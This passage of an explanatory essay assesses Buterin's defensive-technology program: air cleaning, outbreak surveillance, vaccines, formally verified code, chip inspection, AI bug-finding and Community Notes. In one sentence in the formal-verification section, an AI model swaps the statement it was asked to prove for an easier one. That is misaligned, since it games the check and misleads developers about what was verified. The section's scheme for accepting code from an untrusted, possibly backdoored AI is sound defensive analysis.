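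Studies in schools allow a direct check on the factor of 4. In two Swiss classes, filters cut the concentration of particles by 77 percent, a factor of slightly more than 4, according to *Air Cleaners and Respiratory Infections in Schools*. The estimated risk of infection fell by only 27 percent, a factor of 1.4, and even that estimate is uncertain because the study had only 38 students. In 200 American classrooms, filters did not reduce the overall amount of virus in the air, according to Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds HEPA Purifiers Alone May Not Be Enough*.

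| Trial | Equipment | How many times infections fell | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Bristol | Portable filters in care homes | No difference | Not given |
| Shoubridge and colleagues | Conventional ultraviolet, shared areas | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| *Air Cleaners and Respiratory Infections in Schools* | Portable filters in classrooms | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.3 |
| Kristensen and colleagues, fewer lamps | Far-UVC in common rooms | 8 | 3 to 25 |
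| Kristensen and colleagues, more lamps | Far-UVC in common rooms and bedrooms | 1.4 | 0.5 to 4.3 |

A number below 1 means that infections rose. The ranges for the Danish homes are too narrow because they do not account for differences between individual homes.

Older evidence is just as mixed. *Decreased Respiratory-Related Absenteeism among Preschool Students* (Ryan, 2023) used the records of a preschool that installed upper-room ultraviolet lamps in December 1945 to estimate that absences for respiratory illness fell by a third to a half in every season except high summer. That same winter, measles infected 84 percent of the unvaccinated children in a New York State school that had ultraviolet lamps, according to *Estimating the nationwide transmission risk of measles in US schools*. Later researchers blamed such failures on children sharing air elsewhere, for example on school buses.

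This explanation also suggests why trials may underestimate the effect of cleaning the air in every building. Visitors and staff can still catch a virus in untreated buildings and bring it into a care home in a trial. If every building cleaned its air, fewer of them would arrive infected. Small reductions also compound. If cleaner air cut transmission by 9 percent in each round of infection, the tenth round would be 61 percent smaller. Still, no randomized trial has come close to a fourfold reduction in infections.

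Better evidence may come soon. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a French trial in 12 nursing homes, scheduled to end in April 2026. Hidden filters block the light in some of the devices so that nobody knows which ones work. A Canadian trial of far-UVC, *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly*, enrolled 550 people and ended in May 2025. UNMC's *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient* (2025) describes grants from the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity for testing far-UVC in real buildings.

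### Finding an outbreak early

Early warning matters because infections multiply. If each case leads to three more every five days, responders who start ten days earlier face about a ninth as many new infections. For early warning, Buterin wants to combine online reports, sewage tests for known diseases, and genetic sequencing that can also find new ones.

Researchers at the University of New South Wales built EPIWATCH, which uses AI to scan news and social media in many languages for signs of an outbreak, such as a cluster of unexplained pneumonia. Balvi, a fund that Buterin set up, has supported this kind of work. EPIWATCH needs no samples and can pick up a rumor before any laboratory has tested a patient. But it cannot identify a virus, and it depends on people being free to report what they see. Its developers can test it on past outbreaks, but new pandemics are too rare for a randomized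 trial.

Sewage testing doesn't depend on people reporting symptoms, because infected people shed the pathogen's genetic material whether or not they feel ill. Most such tests use PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect, so they can miss an entirely new virus. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. If one fragment in ten million comes from a new virus, a laboratory that reads a million fragments will probably miss it, while one that reads a billion will find about a hundred fragments of it. Reading more fragments costs more, so early detection depends largely on how much a city is willing to pay.

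The laboratory must then decide whether an unfamiliar fragment is dangerous. Software can compare it with known viruses, and AI models that have learned patterns from many genomes can estimate what it does even when it barely resembles them. A simpler method looks for fragments whose share of the sample grows steadily each week, as a spreading pathogen's would. It doesn't require knowing what the fragment does, so it could catch a pathogen that someone had deliberately made unlike any known one.

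### Testing people and rooms

To reduce transmission by Buterin's factor of 3, quarantine must prevent two-thirds of the infections that infected people would otherwise cause. But some infections happen before anyone gets a positive result, and some people do not stay home. In his 2042 story, 60 percent of people follow the quarantine rule. If they quarantined completely after a positive result, and 20 percent of infections happened before it, quarantine would prevent 48 percent of infections, a factor of 1.9. Even if every test were instant, 60 percent compliance would give a factor of only 2.5, though masks might make up the difference.

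CIDRAP's *Point-of-care respiratory virus testing in nursing homes could prevent hospital transfers* describes a trial of whether faster results stop outbreaks, in which researchers in Toronto randomly assigned 20 nursing homes to use PCR machines on site or to send samples to a laboratory as usual. Homes with the machines did not have fewer or smaller outbreaks, but they tested twice as much and so found more cases, which may have hidden a real reduction. They also sent about four fewer residents per 100 beds to emergency departments, partly because residents with flu started treatment sooner. Quarantine is hard to test in nursing homes, since residents need daily care from staff who move between rooms, but the trial gives no support for a threefold reduction.

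To be useful, the pocket air tester in Buterin's story would have to pick out one dangerous virus and show that there was enough of it to infect people. The American researchers found at least one of 19 respiratory viruses in 98 percent of their classroom air samples, so a device as sensitive as their method might beep in nearly every classroom. The Swiss researchers found viruses in only 2 of 105 air samples, although 50 of 448 saliva samples from their students were positive, so a device like theirs might stay silent next to an infected student. For known viruses, building a useful tester is mostly an engineering problem. For a new virus, the tester would not work until a laboratory had read the sequence.

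### Vaccines that local laboratories can make

Developers of an open-source vaccine publish its design and manufacturing steps so that others can make and check it. In 2023, Buterin set the goal of making vaccines available worldwide within a month of the start of a pandemic, using nasal sprays or inhaled mists that people could take without a nurse. His examples included RaDVaC, a group of volunteer scientists who published a recipe for a nasal Covid vaccine in 2020 and tried it on themselves. They showed that a small group can design and make a vaccine quickly, but not that their vaccine prevents disease.

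Vaccine design is already fast. Moderna settled on the sequence of its Covid vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorize the vaccine until December. Trials and manufacturing took up nearly all of the time in between. AI that designs a vaccine in an hour would barely shorten the wait unless trials and production also became faster. Local production would help poor countries that would otherwise wait for supplies, but each laboratory would need a way to prove that its doses were pure.

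AI may contribute more by designing vaccines that work against viruses nobody has seen yet. The Business Standard opinion column *US vaccine policy risks undermining use of tech to advance medical science* describes a flu vaccine from a Cambridge laboratory that targets parts of the virus that don't change as it mutates. The columnist claims that AI made the vaccine without human help, but cites no trial results.

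Buterin's factor of 1.5 refers to a general strengthening of the immune defenses in the nose and lungs, not a vaccine against one disease. Ransohoff, Petty and Sok (2026), in *Ending respiratory infections*, announced Intercept, a $500 million charitable fund for products that do this and for air cleaning. They want a shot, spray or pill that prevents more than 75 percent of symptomatic infections and that about 60 percent of people would take. If it blocked infection as well as it blocked symptoms, it would cut transmission by a factor of about 1.8, more than Buterin assumed. No such product exists yet. Ransohoff and colleagues warn that a product that acts too narrowly will miss most viruses, while one that stimulates the immune system too broadly may cause side effects.

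### Multiplying the layers

If Buterin's three measures work as he estimates, an infected person causes one-eighteenth as many infections as before. Measles, with an R0 of 12 to 18, is the hardest test among existing diseases. An 18-fold cut lowers that R0 to between 0.67 and 1, just enough to stop the disease. A 10-fold cut, the bottom of his range, leaves it between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles would still spread. His claim about measles holds only near the top of his range. Most people are already immune to measles, which makes it much easier to stop than an equally contagious new virus to which nobody is immune.

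His estimate also assumes that each measure affects all transmission, but people infect each other on buses, in kitchens and in bedrooms, where there may be no filter or lamp. If a measure reaches a share *c* of transmission and cuts it there by a factor *k*, it cuts total transmission by a factor of 1 / (1 − *c* + *c*/*k*). If each measure reaches half of transmission, the factor of 4 for clean air becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.125), or 1.6. The factor for quarantine falls from 3 to 1.5, and the immune factor falls from 1.5 to 1.2. Together they cut transmission by a factor of about 2.9 instead of 18.

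| R0 of the disease | After an 18-fold cut | After a 10-fold cut | After a 2.9-fold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.04 |
| 12 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 18 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 6.3 |

Reaching half of transmission is not a pessimistic assumption. Ransohoff and colleagues note that only about 40 percent of American commercial buildings have fire sprinklers, a far older safety device. They put the R0 of most seasonal respiratory viruses between 1 and 3, so a 2.9-fold cut would still stop nearly all of those, but a virus as contagious as measles would keep spreading fast. Stronger lamps would not solve this, because a measure that reaches half of transmission can at most halve the total, even if it works perfectly there. Three such measures can cut it at most 8-fold, so defenders must reach more places to stop the most contagious diseases.

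All these products assume that the measures act independently, meaning that transmission missed by one measure is no more likely to be missed by the others. If rich districts installed everything and poor districts nothing, so that the same half of transmission received all three measures, total transmission would fall by a factor of only 1.9, and by less if people in the unprotected districts mostly infected one another. If clean air instead covered one half, while quarantine and immune protection covered the other, transmission would fall by a factor of 4.2. Defenders should therefore put tests and preventive medicines where clean air is hardest to provide, such as in homes.

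### What AI adds for defenders and attackers

AI helps defenders scan reports for outbreaks, interpret unfamiliar genetic sequences, and design vaccines and other proteins. Filters, lamps and masks do not need AI, yet clean air has the largest factor in Buterin's estimate. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI speeds up attackers more than defenders because software that helps someone work with pathogens improves as fast as AI does, while people still have to install filters building by building. Buterin replies that if AI becomes powerful enough to transform the economy, it will also install sensors and lamps quickly. This helps only if they are installed before the attack.

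The evidence on how much AI helps attackers is mixed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. Some could use large language models and the internet, while the others had only the internet. About 5 percent of the group with AI and 7 percent of the group without it finished the core tasks, a difference that chance could explain. The group with AI did slightly better on most individual tasks, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best.

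More recent warnings mostly concern people with more skill. Scharfman and Strahle report that AI models now outperform experts at diagnosing problems in laboratory work. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. These findings are consistent with the novice trial, because a model can give excellent advice that a beginner lacks the practical skill to follow.

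Models that specialize in biology raise a further problem, because designing a useful protein or virus takes much the same knowledge as designing a harmful one. Researchers recently used AI to design viruses that kill *E. coli* bacteria but do not infect people, hoping to treat infections that resist antibiotics. Wain-Hobson, in *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm*, notes that the researchers built 285 of the designs and only 16 worked. The model had learned from more than 14,000 genomes of one group of bacterial viruses, and he points out that there is far less data on how animal viruses adapt to spread between people. His argument is a reason to doubt that today's models could design a pandemic virus, but more data could weaken it.

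This complicates Buterin's preference for open source. Publishing the recipe for a vaccine helps nearly everyone and gives an attacker little, but publishing a model that designs viruses gives attackers and defenders the same tool, and nobody can recall it. Defenders must also show in trials that a new medicine is safe before many people take it, a delay that attackers do not face. Wain-Hobson reports that the United States has barred researchers from turning AI designs into real pathogens, and he asks what other countries will do.

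## Cyber defense: secure code, secure hardware and AI bug-finding

Wiblin's rule of thumb suggests that software is easier to defend than the human body, because software owners can fix a weakness without a clinical trial. But developers add flaws when they write new code, and many users never install patches. Buterin therefore favors defenses that limit the damage a flaw can do or rule out certain flaws before the program runs.

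In 2023, Buterin agreed with security professionals that computer security was in a terrible state, but thought people underrated its progress. He pointed to cryptocurrency, where anyone who could hack the wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars, yet most of that money had not been stolen in over a decade. This shows that well-protected systems can withstand highly motivated thieves, but it is weaker evidence about hospitals and water companies, which have less money and expertise for security.

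### Sandboxes and small cores

A sandbox is a restricted space where a program runs without access to the rest of the computer. On a traditional desktop system, a photo editor can usually read every file its user can, including tax records. The same editor running in a web browser can read only the photos the user opens in it, so a criminal who takes control of it through a malicious image can't reach the tax records. Buterin welcomed the shift from installed programs to browser-based ones partly for this reason.

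The sandbox fails if the browser that enforces it has a serious flaw. Engineers try to keep the trusted computing base small, which is the code that must work for everything else to stay safe. Suppose good programmers leave one serious flaw in every 10,000 lines. A system of 20 million lines would contain 2,000 flaws. If sandboxes confine all but 20,000 of those lines, only two flaws could give an attacker control of the whole system.

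Several of Buterin's 2023 examples apply this idea. Many phones contain a chip with its own small operating system, which can protect a user's secret keys even after an attacker takes over the rest of the phone, though the attacker may still trick the owner into approving a payment. GrapheneOS is a more secure version of Android, and QubesOS splits a desktop computer into isolated compartments, so a malicious email attachment cannot reach the compartment used for banking. Buterin found GrapheneOS very usable and QubesOS somewhat less so. He also wanted hardware to replace passwords, which are hard to remember and easy to eavesdrop on.

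In *Vitalik: What is the key to the next phase of Ethereum?*, an essay that the news site ChainCatcher published in translation, Buterin (2026) expects software to keep splitting into a secure core and unsafe edges. He thinks AI will produce a lot of hasty code, and that people can often tolerate its flaws at the edges, where a sandbox contains them. He wants developers to use AI to make the core safer and smaller rather than to add features to it. He expects operating system kernels and Ethereum to become such cores.

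### Using code from an AI nobody trusts

Testing can miss flaws that appear only on inputs nobody tried. Formal verification covers every input by mathematically proving that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A small program called a proof checker confirms that each step of the proof is valid.

Buterin uses the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) to show how a short proof can cover infinitely many cases. Each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it, and he claims that every third number is even and the rest are odd. The first three are odd, odd and even. The next three must be odd + even = odd, even + odd = odd, and odd + odd = even, so the pattern repeats forever. He also writes the proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so that a computer can check it.

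Proofs about real programs are much longer, and few people can write them. Even for mathematics on paper the work is slow. The programmer chihchengliang (2026) spent two to three weeks putting a one-page proof of a theorem about voting into Lean. AI can now write many such proofs, and the checker lets a developer accept them from an AI that nobody trusts:

1. The developer writes the specification, or reads one that the AI has drafted.
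2. The AI writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. It can work on this for hours without supervision.
3. The checker examines the proof. If the program contains a mistake or a back door that violates the specification, no valid proof exists and the checker rejects whatever the AI submits.
4. The developer confirms that the AI proved the right statement.

The final check is necessary because an AI can prove a different statement from the one intended. Buterin once gave a proof to Leanstral, an openly available model that he can run on his laptop, and it replaced the statement with an easier one. Reading the statement takes far less time than reading the proof. According to chihchengliang, a paper on a tool called Lean Atlas estimates that 95 to 99 percent of proofs need no human review if people trust Lean's checker and its main library of mathematics. Reviewers would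 still need to read the definitions, because Lean cannot check whether they are right.

Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers and specifies that "the output must be in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the checker will accept the proof. The developer should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Omissions are harder to spot in the specification for a payment system, because that specification may be nearly as long as the program.

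Buterin accepts that no proof can show that a program does what people want, because nobody can write down human intentions completely. He proposes stating the intention in several different ways and checking that the statements agree. A developer could write a slow version that is easy to read, have an AI write a fast version that is almost unreadable, and have the AI prove that the two always give the same answer. The developer could also ask ten friends to list properties the program should have. A property the developer forgets would then be missed only if all the friends forget it too.

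His essay also collects cases in which systems had flaws despite being backed by proofs. In 1979, the computer scientist Michael Rabin designed an encryption method and proved that anyone who could break it could also factor very large numbers, which nobody knows how to do quickly. Ronald Rivest pointed out that, by the same reasoning, an attacker who tricked the recipient into decrypting chosen messages could use the answers to factor the number that protected the key. CompCert, a verified program that translates source code into machine instructions, sometimes produced a number too large for the 16 bits available because its model of the processor set no limit on the number's size.

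Other flaws were in parts that nobody had verified. In November 2025, Filippo Valsorda reported that a cryptographic library from Cryspen, a company known for verified software, produced different keys from the same input on different machines. Cryspen had not finished the proofs for the code that ran on certain chips.

Formal verification works best where the goal is much simpler than the program. Encryption is a good example, because its code is intricate but people can state fairly briefly what an eavesdropper must not learn. Companies already use formal verification for this kind of code. Lean (2026), from the project behind the Lean proof language, describes SampCert, which generates random noise to hide individuals in published statistics. SampCert has more than 12,000 lines of proof, and Amazon uses it in a commercial service. Verified code need not be slow, since SampCert runs more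 than twice as fast as a common alternative on one of its main tasks. Microsoft has rewritten its main cryptographic library in Rust, and a tool translates that code into Lean for verification, so engineers do not have to write it in a special style.

The most enthusiastic account of AI-written proofs comes from Yoichi Hirai, an engineer who is building a verified version of the program that runs Ethereum's applications. In zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, he describes approving AI-written proofs from his phone once the automatic check passes, at 200 to 600 changes a day. Nobody can carefully read that many changes, so the safety of the result rests on the specification and the checker. Hirai (2026), in *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, warned that people must still compare the definitions with reality. He recommended programming languages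 that take a few pages to describe rather than tens of thousands.

### Checking the chip

A proof about software assumes that the chip carries out its instructions correctly. A dishonest manufacturer could add a hidden circuit that leaks secret keys, and reading the software would not reveal it. Buterin names IRIS (infra-red, in situ), a method developed by the hardware engineer Andrew Huang, as one current effort to make chips easier to check. Silicon blocks visible light but lets some infrared through, so an inspector can shine infrared light on the back of a chip and photograph the circuits inside while the chip is still attached to its circuit board.

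The inspector then compares the photograph with the chip's published design, or with a chip known to be good. The image is too coarse to show individual transistors in modern chips, so it can reveal a large added circuit but may miss a small change. The method also requires packaging that leaves the back of the chip exposed. Buterin wants manufacturers of critical components to design their production lines so that people can check each stage, and he expects AI-driven automation to make this easier.

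Even a chip that matches its design can leak information. Its power use varies slightly with the data it handles, and an attacker a few meters away who records the electrical signals from hundreds of thousands of encryptions may be able to work out the secret key. To prove that a chip resists such attacks, engineers must make assumptions about what the attacker can measure. One common model limits how many points in the circuit the attacker can observe, but it doesn't cover cases in which a single signal reveals both the old and the new value at one point.

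### Proving a fact without revealing an identity

Secure code does not prevent fake accounts, and the usual remedies reduce privacy. Buterin complained in 2023 that protection against spam had made it hard to run an independent email service, and that websites increasingly required visitors to log in and blocked tools that hide their location. Most such websites need to check that a visitor is a real person who has not already signed up many times, but they rarely need the visitor's name.

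A zero-knowledge proof can provide this. A modern passport contains a chip with the owner's details and the government's digital signature. The owner's phone reads the chip and produces a proof that the owner holds a passport signed by that government. The website can check the proof without receiving any other information about the owner. To prevent repeat sign-ups, the phone can also calculate a code from the passport and the website's name. The same passport always gives the same code on that website but a different code elsewhere, so two websites cannot use the codes to match their records.

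The government may be able to recalculate the codes from passport data it holds, unless the design adds a secret that only the owner knows. The proof also cannot show that the person using the passport is its rightful owner or is acting freely, so someone could pay a thousand people to sign up.

Buterin's working example is Zupass, which lets people prove that they hold a ticket or belong to a group without showing who they are. Hundreds of people used it at Zuzalu, a temporary community in Montenegro in 2023, and thousands used it for tickets at an Ethereum conference. Zuzalu residents could also vote anonymously, with the software checking only that they were residents. Both groups were technically minded, so their experience does not show that the general public would find Zupass easy to use.

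None of this requires AI, but AI could help people trust it. In his story about a pandemic in 2042, Buterin imagines people sharing air-quality data through privacy software while their personal AIs check formal proofs that the software works.

### Why Buterin expects defenders to win

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which, in one ending, a superintelligence kills humanity. Buterin's 2025 response to it included a case for optimism about computer security:

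1. If only attackers have an excellent AI bug-finder, they will find many flaws.
2. If such tools are openly available, developers can run them automatically every time they change a program.
3. Developers will then find the flaws before release, and attackers will have none left to use.

He expects some flaws to survive because it is hard to state what people want, and others to remain in unimportant software because companies will use better tools to write more code rather than safer code. He argues that neither kind matters for a question as simple as whether an attacker can take over "the thing keeping us alive". The Cryspen case makes that less certain, since it involved cryptographic code, the sort that developers have the most reason to check.

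Buterin supported the argument with a chart that showed flaws per thousand lines of code declining over time when developers use the best security techniques. An AI research tool from OpenAI compiled the survey behind the numbers, so the chart is weak evidence unless someone checks the underlying sources. The total number of flaws can also rise while the rate per line falls. If the rate halves while programs triple in length, the total rises by half.

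His better argument is that if a hundred million superintelligent AIs could not write code without such flaws, superintelligence would be much weaker than *AI 2027* assumes. But being able to write secure code does not ensure that a water company installs it, or that ordinary developers have an AI as good as the attacker's.

The number of flaws an attacker can find after the developer's repairs depends on the attacker's tool. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the developer uses a tool to find 90 and repairs them. An attacker with an equally good but independent tool finds 9 of the remaining 10. If the attacker's tool misses the same flaws as the developer's, it finds none. A better tool that can detect 95 of the original flaws, including the 90 already repaired, finds 5.

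| Attacker's tool | Usable flaws in an updated copy | Usable flaws in a copy nobody updated |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good and independent | 9 | 90 |
| Equally good, misses the same flaws | 0 | 90 |
| Better, finds 95 flaws | 5 | 95 |

The developer can also use several tools. A second independent tool would leave about one flaw, and a third would leave one flaw in every ten programs of this size. If all the tools miss the same flaws, the extra tools add nothing, and an attacker who obtains a different kind of tool will find all the flaws they missed.

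Different bug-finders often find the same flaws. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 18 flaws that developers had repaired before Anthropic reported them. It also noted that AISLE, another security company, had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, well before Anthropic reported it. But two independent tools that each find 90 percent of the flaws would have about 81 percent of them in common, so duplicates do not prove that the tools miss the same ones.

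The right-hand column of the table matters more in practice. Flaws that developers fix before release never reach users, which is why Buterin emphasizes that stage. Software already running in hospitals and factories benefits only if someone updates it. Some old machines cannot accept updates, and an attacker can study a patch to learn which flaw it fixed. Buterin has suggested making owners liable when an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure or replace old machines.

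### What happened when AI began finding flaws in bulk

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own, and gave a group of organizations access through Project Glasswing. Mozilla used it to find 271 security flaws and fixed them in Firefox 150. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, Mozilla had seen no flaws that "couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher". Mozilla argued that flaws are finite and that defenders can finally find them all.

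Any one version of Firefox has a finite number of flaws, but Mozilla keeps writing new code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos as it had in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. A developer who had stopped after using the earlier model would probably have left many flaws for an attacker with the newer one to find.

The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favors defenders if they can fix the flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. Anthropic's own figures suggest that fixing the flaws and delivering the fixes is the hard part. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers. The Openwall mailing list (2026) recorded the public totals in May, and Anthropic (2026) published newer ones in November.

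| Open-source flaws that Anthropic reported | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between May and November, the share of reported flaws that had been repaired doubled from 6 to 12 percent, while the backlog tripled. In May, Anthropic partly attributed the low number of repairs to timing, since the usual 90 days between a report and publication had barely begun. By November, those 90 days had passed for all the flaws reported by May, but even if all 629 repairs had gone to those flaws, fewer than 40 percent of them would have been repaired. At the average pace of repair from May to November, clearing the November backlog would take nearly four years, even with no new reports.

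Those figures probably overstate the problem. Developers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may not notice. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. Outside security firms confirmed 94 percent of the 6,376 AI findings they reviewed, but they gave priority to the most serious ones, and about 31,000 more await review. On the other hand, repairing a flaw does not protect users right away. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library in billions of devices, that would let a criminal forge security certificates and run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The project has since fixed it, but a device stays exposed until its maker builds the fix into an update and the owner installs it.

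Volunteers are the main bottleneck. Several told Anthropic that they had too little time to handle the bug reports, and some asked it to slow down. Companies that repair their own code moved faster. Anthropic says customers used one of its publicly available models to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Buterin's argument seems to hold best for developers with staff and money, which the volunteers who maintain widely shared code may need.

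Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the tiny number of repairs suspicious and criticized Anthropic for withholding the details. Anthropic replies that publishing them early would help attackers. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so outsiders can later check that it has not altered the record, but the fingerprints do not show whether an unpublished flaw is serious.

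Independent data at least confirm a surge in disclosed flaws. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that 21 major software organizations disclosed more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws in June 2026 as in any month before the Mythos announcement. It attributes part of the rise to better tools, but cautions that people may also have been looking harder. The count includes only reported flaws, so it cannot show how many remain.

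### Who gets the strongest tools

Attackers benefit from the same abilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built two simulations of multi-step cyberattacks. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both. This shows that the model can link separate flaws into a full attack, but not how it would fare against a real company whose staff were watching for intruders.

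Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. In May, it argued that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such models, and that others would soon build equally capable ones. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has also launched an effort to use its most advanced models to harden critical software before attackers can use such models to attack it.

Restricted access gives defenders a head start, which fits the "differential" part of d/acc. It also lets a company decide who counts as a defender, which conflicts with the "decentralized" part. A volunteer outside the chosen group must rely on Anthropic's reports or on public models, which may lag behind an attacker's. Buterin dislikes any future in which security depends on trusting a few powerful organizations. He also rejects the view that defenders must always spend more on AI than their attackers,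 a requirement that would favor the largest companies. A correct proof removes the need to outspend attackers, because they cannot find a violation of a property that the program provably has, however much they spend.

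## Information defense: fact-checking, forecasting and personal AI assistants

Buterin concluded in 2023 that information defense is more collective than cyber defense, because defenders need the judgment of a large group of people to work out what is true and which schemes are frauds. In cyber defense, a developer can prove that a program meets its specification because people can agree on what the program must never do. Nobody can write such a specification for public debate, where people often disagree about who the attacker is. When a politician's post leaves out half the facts, for example, his supporters may see the person who corrects it as the attacker.

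*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) cites evidence that professional fact-checkers reduce the spread of false claims. But it also cites a 2019 survey in which about half of Americans considered fact-checkers biased, a view far more common among Republicans than Democrats. Fact-checkers also work more slowly than posts spread. Community Notes instead relies on volunteers to write corrections, and an algorithm decides which ones everyone sees.

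### How Community Notes chooses a note

Volunteers on X, called contributors, write short notes about posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". Until the end of February 2022, the site, then called Twitter, showed a note if at least 84 percent of raters marked it helpful. That rule favored whichever side had more raters, since contributors tend to rate notes from political opponents as unhelpful, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). *Birdwatch* (2022) introduced the replacement, a bridging algorithm, which favors notes that raters on both sides of a divide approve.

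The algorithm counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts each one with a formula:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains the terms:

- *μ* is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is the leniency of this particular rater.
- *i*ₙ is the note's own term, the helpfulness that remains after the formula accounts for who rated the note.
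- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if the two lean the same way and negative if they lean opposite ways.

The algorithm finds the numbers, called factors, that best predict the ratings, without being given raters' party affiliations. Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that raters with negative factors tend to be on the left and those with positive factors on the right. Bertani and colleagues caution that the factors may also reflect disagreements unrelated to party. According to them, a note that scores 0.40 or more counts as helpful, and X shows it to everyone, while a note that scores −0.08 or less counts as unhelpful. Notes in between keep the status "needs more ratings".

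Suppose *μ* is 0.2, every rater is equally lenient (*i*ᵤ = 0), right-leaning raters have a factor of +1 and left-leaning raters have a factor of −1. Eighteen right-leaning raters call a partisan note helpful, and two left-leaning raters call it unhelpful. The formula fits these ratings if 0.2 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 1 and 0.2 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0, so *i*ₙ is 0.3 and *f*ₙ is 0.5. Eight of ten raters on each side call another note helpful. The formula must give 0.8 for both sides, so *i*ₙ is 0.6 and *f*ₙ is 0.

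| | Partisan note | Note that both sides approve |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning raters who call it helpful | 18 of 18 | 8 of 10 |
| Left-leaning raters who call it helpful | 0 of 2 | 8 of 10 |
| Share of all raters | 90% | 80% |
| Result under the old 84 percent rule | Shown | Not shown |
| Note's own term | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Result under the bridging algorithm | Not shown | Shown |

A thousand more approvals from the right would leave the partisan note at 0.30, while one approval from either of the two left-leaning raters would raise it to 0.55. The real algorithm also pulls each note's own term toward zero so that a handful of ratings can't decide the result. If the pull is as strong as five extra raters who all found the note average, the note that both sides approve scores 0.30 after five ratings, 0.40 after ten and 0.48 after twenty. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly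 Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at the AI company SpaceXAI, puts the practical minimum at ten ratings.

The algorithm stops one side from pushing a note through, but it also lets either side block one. If eleven more right-leaning raters called the second note in the table unhelpful, its own term would fall from 0.60 to 0.39 and X would hide it. Columbia Journalism Review describes a possible case, in which a note corrected a post claiming that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots. The note reached helpful status in about three hours. A Telegram channel then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate it unhelpful, and about a day later it lost that status. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the campaign worked. Reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and one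 other. The algorithm ignores people who have rated fewer than ten notes and filters out those who consistently depart from the consensus. A crowd of new accounts would therefore have little effect, but experienced raters who act together remain a threat.

Agreement across the political divide is also only a proxy for truth. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Allen and colleagues, which found that 97 percent of the notes it examined on Covid and vaccines were entirely accurate, but those topics have authoritative sources. On the most divisive posts, a correct note that one side resents may never appear.

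### What the notes achieve

The new rule may have changed how contributors behave. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after the switch. Contributors' estimated viewpoints became less sharply divided into two camps, even among people who took part in both periods, but the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32 to 39 percent. Bertani and colleagues suspect that newcomers are partly responsible. They must show that their ratings match the eventual consensus before they may write notes, and spotting a flaw in a bad note takes less work than checking the sources of a good one. Independent evaluators scored notes from after the switch higher on average, but chance could explain the difference. Other changes at Twitter may also have affected all these results.

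Miller and colleagues cite Slaughter and colleagues' finding that reposts fell 46 percent after a note appeared, and Chuai and colleagues' finding that notes roughly doubled the odds that the poster deleted the post. But according to Bertani and colleagues, only about 13 percent of posts for which someone writes a note ever display one, and it appears 26 hours after the post on average. Half of a typical post's reposts happen within about six hours.

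A rough calculation of how much the delay reduces a note's effect assumes that the pace of reposting halves every six hours and that a note prevents 46 percent of the reposts still to come.

| Note appears after | Share of reposts still to come | Share of all reposts prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 71% | 33% |
| 6 hours | 50% | 23% |
| 18 hours | 13% | 6% |
| 26 hours | 5% | 2% |

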